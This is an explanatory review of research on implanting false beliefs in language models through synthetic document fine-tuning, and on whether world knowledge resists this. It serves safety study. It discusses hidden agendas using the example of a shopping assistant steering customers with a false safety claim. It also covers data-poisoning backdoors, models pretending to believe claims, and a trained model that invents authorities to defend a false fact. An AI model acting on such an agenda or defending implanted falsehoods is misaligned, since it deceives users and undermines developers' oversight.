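# Whether stronger world knowledge makes false beliefs implanted by fine-tuning harder to sustain

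## Implanting false beliefs in language models and measuring them

Large language models get most of their knowledge of the world from the text they are trained on, and further training can add both true and false information. Researchers now add false information deliberately. They have one model write thousands of documents that take a false claim for granted, train a second model on those documents, and then check whether the second model answers questions, writes code and makes estimates as though the claim were true. It often does, but it is much less clear whether this gets harder as models gain world knowledge, since they then have more knowledge that could contradict the claim.

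Whether stronger world knowledge makes implanted false beliefs harder to sustain affects how easily someone could subvert a model. A hidden agenda is an aim that someone trains into a model and conceals from its users and developers, and it may rest on false claims. For example, a shopping assistant might steer customers towards one maker of kitchen appliances because it has been trained to treat as true the false claim that a rival's products are unsafe. Its advice would be sensible given that belief, so it would not need to lie to anyone. If a well-informed model would reject the safety claim because it conflicts with what the model has learned about appliances, the agenda would lose its support, and each better-informed generation of models would be harder to subvert in this way. Developers cannot count on that protection if knowledge makes no difference.

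Nearly all the evidence comes from researchers who wanted the implanting to succeed. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes several uses for it in safety research: overwriting a model's knowledge of dangerous topics with errors, implanting beliefs that lead a misaligned model to reveal its misalignment, and building test models whose beliefs the researchers have chosen. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic documents without implanting falsehoods, to teach models the written specification of how they should behave. Because these researchers refined their methods until the beliefs took hold, their successes show what a skilled and well-equipped trainer can achieve, and their failures are stronger evidence that a belief is hard to implant than failures after a half-hearted attempt would be.

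### How a false claim gets into a model

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The model predicts each next word, and after every prediction the training process slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The text ends at some date, called the model's knowledge cutoff, and doesn't cover later events. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on chosen text. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant or to change how an existing assistant behaves. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so researchers often use low-rank adapters (LoRA). They freeze each original weight matrix W, train two much smaller matrices B and A, and run the model with W + BA in place of W.

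Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on machine-written documents that all assume a chosen claim is true. Wang and colleagues start with a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim holds. In one example, the right way to bake a cake is to heat the oven to 450°F and put frozen butter in the batter, whereas the usual advice is 350°F and butter at room temperature. A language model condenses the description into key facts, lists kinds of document in which they might appear, such as textbook pages and news stories, then writes many documents of each kind and revises them. The model under study then learns to predict the text of these documents, just as it did earlier with ordinary text.

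In the standard version of the method, the model learns about cakes from documents that look nothing like a chat, without being trained to answer questions about them. When a user later asks for a recipe, the model has to draw on what it absorbed from those documents. These researchers use "implanted belief" to mean a claim that the model treats as true as a result of such training.

### The two founding studies

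Wang and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published their study in April 2025. They mainly studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They tried twelve claims, usually training the model on 40,000 documents for each. They also repeated the core experiments on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, a reasoning model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek's R1, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. For each claim they wrote a pair of universe contexts, one for the false version and one for the truth, and generated their tests from the pair.

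Six months later, in a larger study titled *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined how deep such beliefs go. They implanted 24 claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one claim at a time, using LoRA. Each training set contained 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens (word-pieces) each and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The web pages are included to control salience, which is how readily a model brings up an implanted claim, as distinct from whether it accepts the claim. Without them, and without a marker that the researchers put at the start of each synthetic document, the trained model kept bringing up its new belief where it wasn't relevant. One model had learned a false history of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When asked how American regulators usually evaluate drugs for rare diseases, it offered Relyvrio's remarkable trial results as an example. A shopping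 assistant with the same habit would warn people about the rival's toasters when they had asked about curtains, which would soon make someone suspicious. The web pages and the marker reduced the problem but did not quite eliminate it.

Slocum and colleagues also tested what makes the documents effective. They kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of distinct prompts from which a model generated them, down to a single prompt that produced only paraphrases of the universe context. Variety had little effect on how the trained model answered direct questions, but a large effect on whether it used the claim when reasoning about related things. The apparent credibility of the sources hardly mattered. The model was equally convinced by documents that cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all, which is some evidence against the idea that a model weighs the standing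 of a source while it trains.

The two studies are not independent, since Rowan Wang and Samuel Marks worked on both. Slocum and colleagues also developed their version of SDF by trial and error on Llama 3.3 70B, the model on which they report most of their results. Among the open models they compared, implanted beliefs were strongest in the Llama family. They say they cannot tell whether beliefs are unusually easy to implant in Llama models or whether they had fitted their method to Llama.

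### Four classes of false claim

False claims range from those that contradict nothing a model has read to those that contradict nearly every physics textbook. Slocum and colleagues therefore sorted theirs by prior plausibility, which is how likely the model rates a claim to be true before any training on it.

| Class | What the claim contradicts | Example | Claims tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| After-cutoff | Nothing in the training data, because the event is too recent | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a bloc of emerging economies, in January 2025 | 5 |
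| Before-cutoff | Reports of a particular event, but no general knowledge | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the breakaway LIV league in 2022 | 5 |
| Subtle | Technical knowledge, once someone looks closely | Roman concrete heals its own cracks by absorbing methane from the air | 5 |
| Egregious | Basic science or history | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | 9 |

An egregious falsehood like the gravity claim contradicts much of what the model saw in pretraining. In Newton's law, the attraction between two masses is F = Gm₁m₂/r², so doubling the distance r cuts the force to a quarter. With r³ in the denominator, the force would fall to an eighth, which is inconsistent with the planets' orbits and a great many worked exercises. A false claim about Dustin Johnson's career contradicts far less. Wang and colleagues had used three of these classes, but not the subtle one, and both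 teams found that implausible claims were harder to implant.

The sorting is rough, and Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this by calling it a set of heuristics. Their egregious class includes both the 450°F cake, which a careless cook might believe, and the claim that 2 + 2 gives different results in different places. Wang and colleagues counted the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024 as egregious, although nothing in basic astronomy rules it out. One of the five after-cutoff claims, as worded in the published list, is that attackers killed or injured Minnesota lawmakers on June 14, 2025, which did happen. The after-cutoff class is perhaps best understood as mainly a measure of how readily a model takes in news, true or false.

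### Testing for belief

Three tests recur throughout the research, and the shopping assistant can illustrate them.

In Open-Ended Belief, the experimenter asks a free question on the topic, such as whether the rival's toasters are safe to leave plugged in. A second language model reads the answer and judges which version of the facts it supports. MCQ Distinguish is a multiple-choice question with the true and the false version among the options. In Context Comparison the model gets two full accounts, one of a world where the rival's appliances are dangerous and one of a world where they are fine, and has to reason about which is more likely to be true. (Wang and colleagues call this test Generative Distinguish. They also ran a fourth, MCQ Knowledge, which checks whether the model has learned the details of the false story, whether or not the truth is among the options.)

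Context Comparison is the hardest of these tests for an implanted belief to pass, because the model is shown the true account and prompted to reason about it. Results can differ sharply between tests on the same model. After training on the inverse-cube documents, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the inverse-cube law to solve a physics problem, but picked the inverse-square law as correct when it saw both accounts side by side. Wang and colleagues argue that real use will often resemble the harder test. An assistant that works for hours with outside documents may come across the true version and have time to reason about it, as the shopping assistant would if it opened a consumer magazine's safety ratings.

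The usual summary of such a test is a belief rate, the share of answers that agree with the implanted claim and not with the truth. Open-Ended Belief excludes ambiguous answers and refusals from this rate. Refusals are common for recent events. The untrained models declined to answer about half of the after-cutoff questions and the trained ones about a fifth, usually saying that the event fell after their cutoff. An untrained model can also have a high belief rate on after-cutoff claims. Both teams picked newsworthy real events, which tend to be surprising, so the false version in which the event never occurred looked more likely from the start. A belief rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the same model's rate before training.

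Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. They measure it along three dimensions rather than relying only on questions about the claim itself.

Generality is whether the model uses the claim where it is relevant but nobody has mentioned it. For the cake claim, the researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven, write safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Robustness is whether the model keeps to the claim when it is challenged. The researchers told the model that it had just learned something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that supported the claim, had another model argue against it over four turns of conversation, and gave it more time to reason. Researchers measure the third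 dimension, internal representation, with a truth probe rather than from the model's behaviour. The probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a sentence, and predicts whether the model represents that sentence as true or false. Researchers train the probe on ordinary statements known to be true or false, then apply it to the implanted claim and to the truth it replaced.

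### Telling the model, or editing its weights

Two alternatives to SDF require fewer resources. The first is to state the false claim in the model's system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The second is to find the weights that store the true fact and change them directly.

To compare prompting with SDF, Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write twenty system prompts for each claim, as convincing as it could make them, and kept the one that did best on Context Comparison. The prompted models did well on generality, roughly matching the SDF models, and used the false claim when writing code and making estimates. Wang and colleagues had already found that a cruder prompt, which included the whole universe context, matched or beat SDF on plausible claims but did much worse on egregious ones.

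Beliefs implanted by SDF held up better under pressure than prompted ones. When the researchers told the models to distrust what they had recently learned and to reason from first principles, belief fell substantially in the prompted models and only slightly in the SDF models. The debates showed the same pattern, and they avoid a possible objection to the first test, that a prompted model has merely received a second instruction that overrides the first. The opponent in the debates gave no such instruction. In one debate, a prompted model had claimed that Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022, when they had voted to keep them. By the fourth turn it was apologising and calling its own story problematic, though it never fully abandoned it. SDF models more often argued back and cited supporting details from the universe context.

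Slocum and colleagues also told a model that the claim was false and that it should pretend it was true. The model scored well on Open-Ended Belief and MCQ Distinguish, but its score dropped when they also asked it to scrutinise its reasoning. Any finding that rests on those two tests alone, whether about large or small models, therefore leaves open the possibility that the model is only pretending to believe the claim.

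Weight editing works quite differently. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give a clear account of the idea behind the main methods. Certain matrices in the middle layers of a network behave like a lookup table. The subject of a sentence, say the Eiffel Tower, produces a vector k, the key; multiplying it by the weight matrix W yields another vector, the value, which carries the associated fact. To replace the fact, one works out the value v that would produce the new answer and changes the matrix by an amount Δ such that

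(W + Δ)k = v.

The simplest solution is Δ = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk), which gives (W + Δ)k = v. But the same matrix holds many other facts, and Δ may disturb them. AlphaEdit, the method that Slocum and colleagues chose, first collects the keys of a large sample of facts worth keeping. It then allows only edits that don't change the matrix's output for those keys, so in principle it can add the new fact without altering the sampled ones.

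The method works on short facts, as its designers said it would. Suresh and Hariharan made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, each replacing a true fact with a false one. The model preferred the false answer in about 8% of cases before the edits and about 99% afterwards, or 93% when they reworded the question. The method worked better on some newer model families than on others, and its protection of other knowledge began to fail after around 5,000 edits.

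Slocum and colleagues had much less success with AlphaEdit, largely because their claims are stories. AlphaEdit needs a subject and an object to swap, as in changing the capital of France from Paris to Rome, so they broke each universe context into single sentences and rephrased every one in that form. A sentence such as "the amendment passed by 52%–48%" was short enough to edit, but it gave the model no way to connect the vote with Kansas or abortion. When they put the missing context back in, the method tied the new value to a jumble of everything earlier in the sentence. Making many more edits per claim did not help. The edited models often picked up one piece of the story and failed on the rest, and they did poorly on both generality and robustness. This is good evidence that weight editing is a bad tool for implanting a narrative, but it is little evidence of how firmly a model would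 hold a single edited fact. The shopping assistant's belief could be either one short sentence about safety or a whole history of faults and recalls.

More recent work combines prompting with SDF. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained one model on documents about thousands of different false claims, with each document preceded by its claim in a tagged slot in the prompt. They then filled the slot with claims that weren't in the training data. Their measure is stricter than the usual belief rate, because an answer counts only if it acts on the claim and never mentions the prompt as the source. The untrained model, Qwen3-8B, went along with the claims but almost always named the prompt as their source, so its rate on simple questions was 0.09. Training on 100 claims raised that to 0.65, and training on 10,000 raised it to 0.86. The remaining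 gap with SDF is again in robustness. When a user pushed back over several turns, these models gave way more often than models that had gone through ordinary SDF on the claim in question.

### What "belief" means here

These researchers all use working definitions of belief that can be measured, and none claims that a language model has an inner life in which it is convinced of things. Wang and colleagues define belief in a fact loosely, as behaving consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts, and add that it remains uncertain whether models have beliefs in any meaningful sense. Sutradhar and Roger say that a model believes a claim when it behaves as if it does. They don't use the word for claims about the model's own situation, because there they could not tell belief from compliance. Slocum and colleagues set a stricter standard, which they test with probes and debates, and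 they treat belief as a matter of degree.

Those degrees make beliefs hard to measure. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?*, an Alignment Forum post that replicates some of the results of Wang and colleagues, describes models as having a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that anyone could look up, and identifies measurement as the field's core problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku and its two laws of gravity are an example, since there may be no single answer to which law the model "really" believed. The practical question for the shopping assistant is narrower, namely whether it acts on the safety claim in the situations where customers rely on it.

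*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that checking whether SDF has implanted a belief is essentially the same task as checking whether any model holds any belief. Using SDF therefore doesn't rule out that the model is playing a role or would answer differently in another setting. The paper also suggests that whether a belief stays consistent across contexts probably depends mostly on what the belief is about and much less on how the model acquired it.

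## The case that world knowledge protects a model

If a false claim were true, other facts would have to be different too. A model that has learned those facts therefore has more evidence against the claim than a less informed model does, even if neither was trained on a refutation of it.

### How contradictions accumulate

The argument works best for a claim like inverse-cube gravity. A planet's orbital period grows with its distance r from the Sun as r^1.5 under Newton's inverse-square law, but would grow as r² under an inverse-cube law. Neptune is about 30 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so Newton's law gives it a year of about 165 Earth years, which matches observations. An inverse-cube law would give about 900. Under that law, the slightest disturbance would also send a planet spiralling into the Sun or away from it.

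An inverse-cube law of gravity would also conflict with facts outside astronomy. Tides arise because the Moon and the Sun pull harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side. This difference falls off as 1/r³ under Newton's law but as 1/r⁴ under the false one. With the accepted masses, the Sun's effect on the tides would drop from nearly half of the Moon's to about a thousandth of it, and the fortnightly cycle of high spring tides and low neap tides, which needs both bodies, would almost disappear. Satellite orbits would change too. Many television satellites orbit about 36,000 km above the ground, where one orbit takes a day and the satellite stays above the same spot. If gravity had its usual strength at the ground but weakened with the cube of the distance from the Earth's centre, the right height would be about 20,000 km.

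A model that has memorised only Newton's formula knows one fact that contradicts the inverse-cube claim, but a model that also knows the length of Neptune's year, the tide tables and the heights of satellites has several, from separate fields. The trainer can try to explain these facts away. Slocum and colleagues write long universe contexts partly for this purpose, since the bare claim about gravity doesn't specify whether the Earth's year changes or some mechanism preserves it. But each explanation is another false claim with its own consequences, and trainers can only explain the contradictions they have thought of.

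By contrast, a false claim about a minor news event may contradict little besides reports of that event. For example, Wang and colleagues implanted the claim that Saudi Arabia was among twelve nations bidding for the 2034 football World Cup, when it was the only bidder. They also implanted the claim that President Trump had announced a $5 billion AI project called Gateway, when the real announcement was of the $500 billion Stargate project. If a model's training text ends before the announcement, it contains no report that contradicts the false version, however much physics or history the model knows.

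The argument therefore predicts that world knowledge protects a model against some false beliefs more than others. For the shopping assistant, the claim that all of a rival's toasters are dangerous would conflict with test results, recall records and the way toasters are built, while a claim about one faulty thermostat in this year's toaster would conflict with almost none of its existing knowledge.

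### A Bayesian example

Bayes' theorem gives the rule by which an ideal reasoner would combine these considerations. In terms of odds it is

odds after = odds before × W × λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ.

W, the weight of the new documents, is how many times likelier they would be to exist if the claim were true than if it were false. Each λ is the same ratio for one fact the reasoner already knows, and is below 1 when the fact conflicts with the claim. Multiplying these ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent.

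As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the odds on a claim start at 1 to 100, the documents multiply those odds by 10,000, and each conflicting fact is a tenth as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

| Conflicting facts known | Odds on the claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 1 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 5 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |

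Documents that convince a reasoner who knows no conflicting facts leave a reasoner who knows five such facts almost certain that the claim is false. Each extra conflicting fact multiplies the weight of evidence the trainer's documents need for the same result by ten.

Facts that contradict an implanted belief are stronger evidence against it when they are independent of each other. A thousand textbook exercises that use the inverse-square law count as little more than one fact, since a single error in the textbooks would explain them all. Neptune's orbital period and a satellite's altitude count separately because they are measured separately. The same applies to the training documents. If an ideal reasoner learned that one language model had written all 40,000 of them from a single description, it would treat them as roughly one report, and a dubious one. World knowledge would then help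 both by contradicting the implanted belief and by revealing where the documents came from.

### Why fine-tuning need not follow Bayes' rule

Fine-tuning has no step that compares a document with what the model already knows. Each adjustment to the weights simply makes the document's next word more probable. To see what this leaves out, imagine that a single number z controls whether the model completes a sentence about gravity with "cube" or "square", where z is the logarithm of the odds on "cube" and p is the corresponding probability. One training step on a document that says "cube" raises z by

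Δz = η(1 − p),

where η is a constant that the trainer chooses.

The formula has no term for facts about Neptune, so the model's existing knowledge affects only the starting value of z. The push is strongest when the model gives "cube" the lowest probability. Because z is a logarithm, even a very low starting probability leaves only a moderate distance to cover. With η at 0.1, again an illustrative figure, making the initial odds a million times worse would add about 140 training steps. In a real network, the same weights serve many facts at once, and surrounding knowledge may obstruct a change in ways that this toy model omits, though nothing in the procedure guarantees that it will.

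Training also differs from ideal reasoning in its response to repetition. An ideal reasoner learns nothing from reading the same document twice, but in training every pass updates the weights again. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed and cut the number of distinct documents, so that the model saw each one more often. This had little effect on belief in the more plausible claims. But for an egregious claim, that human reviewers always ignore code below certain comments, the belief rate on open questions fell from 80% to 50% when 2,000 documents replaced 40,000. Repetition can apparently substitute for new evidence, though less well when the claim is hard to believe.

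An ideal reasoner also has to keep its beliefs consistent. If it accepts inverse-cube gravity, it must revise its belief about the length of Neptune's year or explain why Neptune is an exception. Fine-tuning can make the false law more probable to a model without changing what the model believes about Neptune. The contradictions then don't prevent the false belief from being implanted, but they remain in the model, which might still use them later.

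### False claims in the prompt

The best evidence that knowledge protects a model comes from experiments that put a false statement in the prompt without changing the model's weights. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) gave models a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" and then had them complete the true version. They measured how much the false sentence raised the wrong answer's logit, the raw score a model gives a word before converting scores into probabilities. In the Cerebras-GPT family, the increase fell from 9.69 in the smallest model (111 million parameters, or trainable weights) to 2.30 in the largest (13 billion). If the other logits stay the same, an increase of 9.69 multiplies the odds of "Munich" by about 16,000, and an increase of 2.30 multiplies them by about 10.

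The boost shrinks with model size as a power law with an exponent of −0.33, so it roughly halves with each tenfold increase in size. A second family, Pythia, had a similar exponent of −0.26. The larger models also scored the right answer higher when there was no false sentence, so knowledge and resistance rose together.

In the same experiment, when the text before the question was a random word, such as "Calculator", the boost to that word more than doubled with model size, from 0.82 to 1.97. Larger models thus copied more when the text made no claim and less when it contradicted their stored knowledge, which makes knowledge a more likely explanation than a general indifference to the prompt. Kukreja and colleagues infer that a filter based on stored knowledge strengthens with size, although they measured only the models' outputs, not their internal workings. The models are also small by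 current standards and had not been trained to act as assistants.

More recent models show the same tendency less consistently. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) contradicted each of 3,462 facts in 19 ways, from a plain assertion to "My brother believes the capital of France is London." They counted how often a model's answers matched the user's claim and how often they matched its own knowledge. Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models followed the user less. The instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, which ranged from 1.7 to 30 billion parameters, mostly followed the user at a high rate regardless of size.

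Du and colleagues tested each model only on facts that it had already answered correctly, so the larger models' advantage can't come simply from knowing answers that the smaller ones didn't. Du and colleagues speculate that more parameters hold more knowledge and so produce stronger priors. This fits the argument from contradictions, but they did not test it. The flat result for Qwen3 suggests that a developer's training choices can cancel any benefit of size. Some of the 19 forms also invite the model to suppose that the claim is true, and a model that follows the user in those cases may be cooperating rather than making a mistake.

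Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, used longer and more realistic material. The dataset pairs 1,635 contested yes/no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with passages from the web that argue either way. For ten Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, on a sample of 100 questions, Naphade measured how far the documents moved the probability of "yes" in either direction. The fitted curve is

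average shift = 0.180 × x^(−0.097),

where x is the number of parameters in billions. It gives a shift of 18 percentage points at 1 billion parameters, 15 at 8 billion and 12 at 70 billion. That is a gentle slope, on which halving the shift would take a model more than a thousand times larger. Size also accounts for less than half of the variation between the models (R² = 0.472).

The paper's text makes the effect look much bigger. It gives shifts of 0.075 for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 0.0074 for Llama 3.1 70B, a tenfold difference. Both figures are far below the curve and close to the change in each model's average probability of "yes" across all questions. Moves towards "yes" and "no" cancel out in that average, so the figures don't show that the smaller model is ten times as changeable. The models differ much less in how often they reversed their answers, which was 17.1%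 of the time for the DeepSeek model and 12.1% for Llama.

When every document opposed the model's initial answer, even Llama 3.1 70B changed its answer on 62.9% of questions. It did so on 69.8% when the documents were paraphrases of a single source, so repetition again changed more answers than independent evidence did. These questions also have no agreed answer, so it is hard to tell whether a model that keeps its answer is well informed and right to do so or just unresponsive to evidence.

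The clearest counter-evidence comes from *Believed but Not Said*, in which Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a model discuss a factual question for 16 rounds. Up to three of the copies were attackers, who all argued for the same false answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked the others what they thought. With no attacker, 0.6% of the copies ended up with the false answer; one attacker raised this to 44.8% and three to 60.5%. Across six models, knowing more of the answers beforehand did not predict resistance. Two of the models knew the same 85% of the facts, but under pressure one abandoned 25% of them and the other 80%.

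That is a serious problem for the simple idea that a model which knows the truth will keep to it, but less of a problem for the argument from contradictions, because many of the facts had few consequences. For example, one false answer was that the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born in Orchies rather than Amsterdam, and little else a model knows depends on his birthplace. Both Huang et al. and Du et al. measured whether each model knew the fact under attack, but neither team measured how many related facts it knew. A direct test would hold the model's size fixed and vary how much it knows about what would follow from the claim.

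### Why some researchers think resistance may grow

Researchers who implant beliefs have suggested that stronger models might resist. Wang and colleagues write that their experiments do not rule out more advanced models recovering the truth through careful introspection, knowledge of the technique or "more robust world models". Sutradhar and Roger, who worked with models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, write that belief could become harder to install in more capable models because these have stronger priors, better introspection and more capacity to notice conflicts with what they know. Both are conjectures about models that the researchers had not tested.

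The mechanisms they name also work differently. A stronger prior lowers the point from which training starts, which only delays the result in the toy model above. Introspection and knowledge of the technique might lead a model to suspect tampering even if the false claim contradicted nothing it knew. Only a better world model, or a better ability to notice conflicts, depends on the claim contradicting something the model knows. Sutradhar and Roger have a particular reason to expect models to notice conflicts, because their method states the false claim in the prompt, where the model can compare it with what it knows. They suggest that training on more false facts might offset gains in introspection.

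### Resisting a prompt and resisting training

The main reply to the protective view is that a model resists a claim in a prompt by a different process from the one by which it resists a change to its weights. A prompt does not change the weights, so a model that reads that the capital of Germany is Munich still has its earlier knowledge of Germany. Both the prompt and that knowledge influence the answer, and a larger model may favour the knowledge. The false sentence has no effect after the conversation ends.

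Fine-tuning changes the weights that hold the model's knowledge. Training applies each update regardless of what the model would have said about the document if asked, so the model can't assess a document and reject it. Afterwards, the claim no longer comes with a source that the model could distrust. The shopping assistant might correctly dismiss a customer's claim that the rival's toasters were unsafe, then make the same claim itself after training on thousands of documents that assumed it. Slocum and colleagues found that prompted beliefs often gave way under pressure while fine-tuned ones mostly held, as one would expect if prompting and fine-tuning differ in this way.

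Knowledge could still matter after training. The model keeps the facts that fine-tuning didn't change, and if it reasons about the implanted claim, it may recall a fact that contradicts the claim. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rejection of the inverse-cube law in Context Comparison may be an example. If stronger models recover the truth more often, this kind of reasoning is a more likely explanation than resistance during training, but it only happens when something leads the model to examine the claim.

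## The case that capability gives no protection

If a model examines a claim only when something leads it to, better judgement helps little during training, because training never requires it to judge whether a claim is true. A more capable model might even be easier to mislead, because it learns more from each document and has more knowledge with which to defend what it has learned.

### Training does not check truth

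Fine-tuning makes a document's successive tokens x₁, x₂ and so on more probable by lowering the quantity L, which adds up how improbable the model found each one:

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The formula has no term for truth, so a true document and a false one have the same L if the model predicts them equally well. The model also generates no text during training, so even one that could refute the inverse-cube law by reasoning step by step has no chance to do so. Much of recent models' ability comes from such reasoning, and that part of their advantage over older models may not help them here.

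A model might still favour true statements if they were easier to predict than false ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov added up the probability a model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong solution the error generator could have produced, then measured the correct solution's share of that total. A share of 50% means no preference. When the errors were random, the share was 59% in a model with 86 million parameters. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the share was 49%, and it stayed between 49% and 51% in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. When consistent false solutions outnumbered correct ones by four to one, the models preferred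 the false version in 90% of pairs.

SDF documents present a consistent falsehood of this kind, and their consistency seems to matter. Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents that sometimes contradicted the universe context, mentioned the claim only vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had Claude revise the documents with different aims. Making them agree with the universe context, or state the claim more directly, substantially strengthened the implanted belief, much more than making them more realistic did.

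Krestnikov's models started with no knowledge, whereas a model that undergoes SDF has already learned Newton's law. The experiments therefore show that the training objective has little built-in preference for truth, but leave open whether earlier knowledge interferes with a false claim. The models did somewhat favor the truth over one false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution (the correct share was 56%), and Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception.

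### Larger models learn more from the same text

Researchers had linked model size to faster learning before anyone studied SDF. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that larger models reproduced more of their training text word for word. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) reported that larger models needed fewer passes over a text to memorise 90% of it. Others studied data poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful examples into the training data. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples gave a 3-billion-parameter model more than twice the error rate of a 770-million-parameter model. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found that larger models picked up harmful behaviour faster on average, although the Gemma 2 family probably showed the reverse.

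Newer results support the same conclusion. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining data compromised models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, even though the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) covers a different technique, in which a second network, the hypernetwork, reads a list of facts and produces a LoRA adapter that contains them. The receiving model's error on test examples fell with its size N as N^(−0.226), or by about 40% for each tenfold increase in size. Enlarging the hypernetwork helped much less.

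The new material in these studies didn't contradict the model's existing knowledge. A typical poisoning attack links a trigger phrase to some behaviour, and no fact about the world contradicts that link. The studies therefore support only half of the argument, that larger models absorb training text more readily. Evidence for the other half, that their greater knowledge doesn't cancel this advantage, comes from SDF itself. Slocum and colleagues found that larger models held implanted claims at least as firmly as smaller ones, and they suggest that larger models generalise better from a small amount of fine-tuning data.

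Knowledge may also help a model defend a false claim. Sutradhar and Roger gave one of their trained models a false fact, then asked it to debug code and to answer a question that called for advice. The model treated the false fact as its own knowledge, invented authorities to support it and dismissed the true version as outdated. A shopping assistant that knows how toasters are built could explain an imaginary fire risk in terms of heating elements and thermostats, while a less informed one could only repeat the warning. This is the least tested part of the argument, since Sutradhar and Roger worked with small models and did not compare how convincing the invented support was across model sizes.

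### Documents that a model can recognise as false

Wang and colleagues had suggested that a model might recover the truth if it knew about SDF. To test this, Slocum and colleagues took the post in which Wang and colleagues described SDF, removed references to the false claims they planned to implant, and trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of it. They then used SDF to implant the claims. The resulting beliefs were as strong as in models that had not been trained on the paraphrases. Adding the post to the system prompt of a model that had already been through SDF made no difference either. Knowing about SDF is evidently not enough, though a model may know that SDF exists without connecting it to the documents it is training on.

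The researchers closed that gap by putting a warning on every document. A short version said the document was synthetic and had been inserted to make models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false story and identified the untrue parts. Both warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. A prefix announcing a fake document from "Makebelievistan" was no more effective.

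When Slocum and colleagues asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily detected these warnings and identified the documents as false. They offer two explanations. The model may not use this ability during training, or it may detect that a document is false and still learn its content. A stronger model that started using the ability during training would gain protection if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is.

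The result for egregious claims gives some support to the view that capability protects, because the warning worked only where the model also had strong knowledge against the claim. But those beliefs were already fragile, so even a weak warning might have been enough to overturn them.

Even without a warning, SDF documents are often easy to recognise. In *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) report that the name "Sarah Chen" once appeared 439,000 times in their synthetic data. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama 3.3 70B to rate how machine-generated 40 of their training documents looked. On most topics it rated them as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents with an explicit warning, but training on them still changed its beliefs.

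After training, the models also rated documents on their own implanted topic as more realistic than the original Llama had. For some plausible claims, such as the false result of the Kansas abortion vote, they rated the documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages. Training had made the models worse at detecting one of the signs that the claim might be false.

One round of revision, intended partly to remove signs of machine writing, made the documents look more synthetic to Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model than Llama. The revision still strengthened the beliefs that the documents implanted in Llama.

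Slocum and colleagues found that the cited institutions made no difference, whereas earlier research had suggested that models learn during training to trust sources that look reliable. Replacing technical language with everyday language did lower belief somewhat, mainly in Context Comparison, where the model has to compare highly technical accounts. But this change also made many documents more generic, so it isn't clear that a loss of authority caused the drop.

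Models also neglect sources when the claim is in the prompt. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them a right or wrong figure attributed to a named news outlet. How far a model moved its answer barely correlated with the outlet's reliability, with a rank correlation between 0.02 and 0.06 for every model, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the researchers had the models rate each outlet's reliability before answering again, the ratings were moderately accurate (0.41), and the models' answers then followed their own ratings much more closely (0.46). As with the disclaimers, the models could judge reliability but hardly used that ability until asked to.

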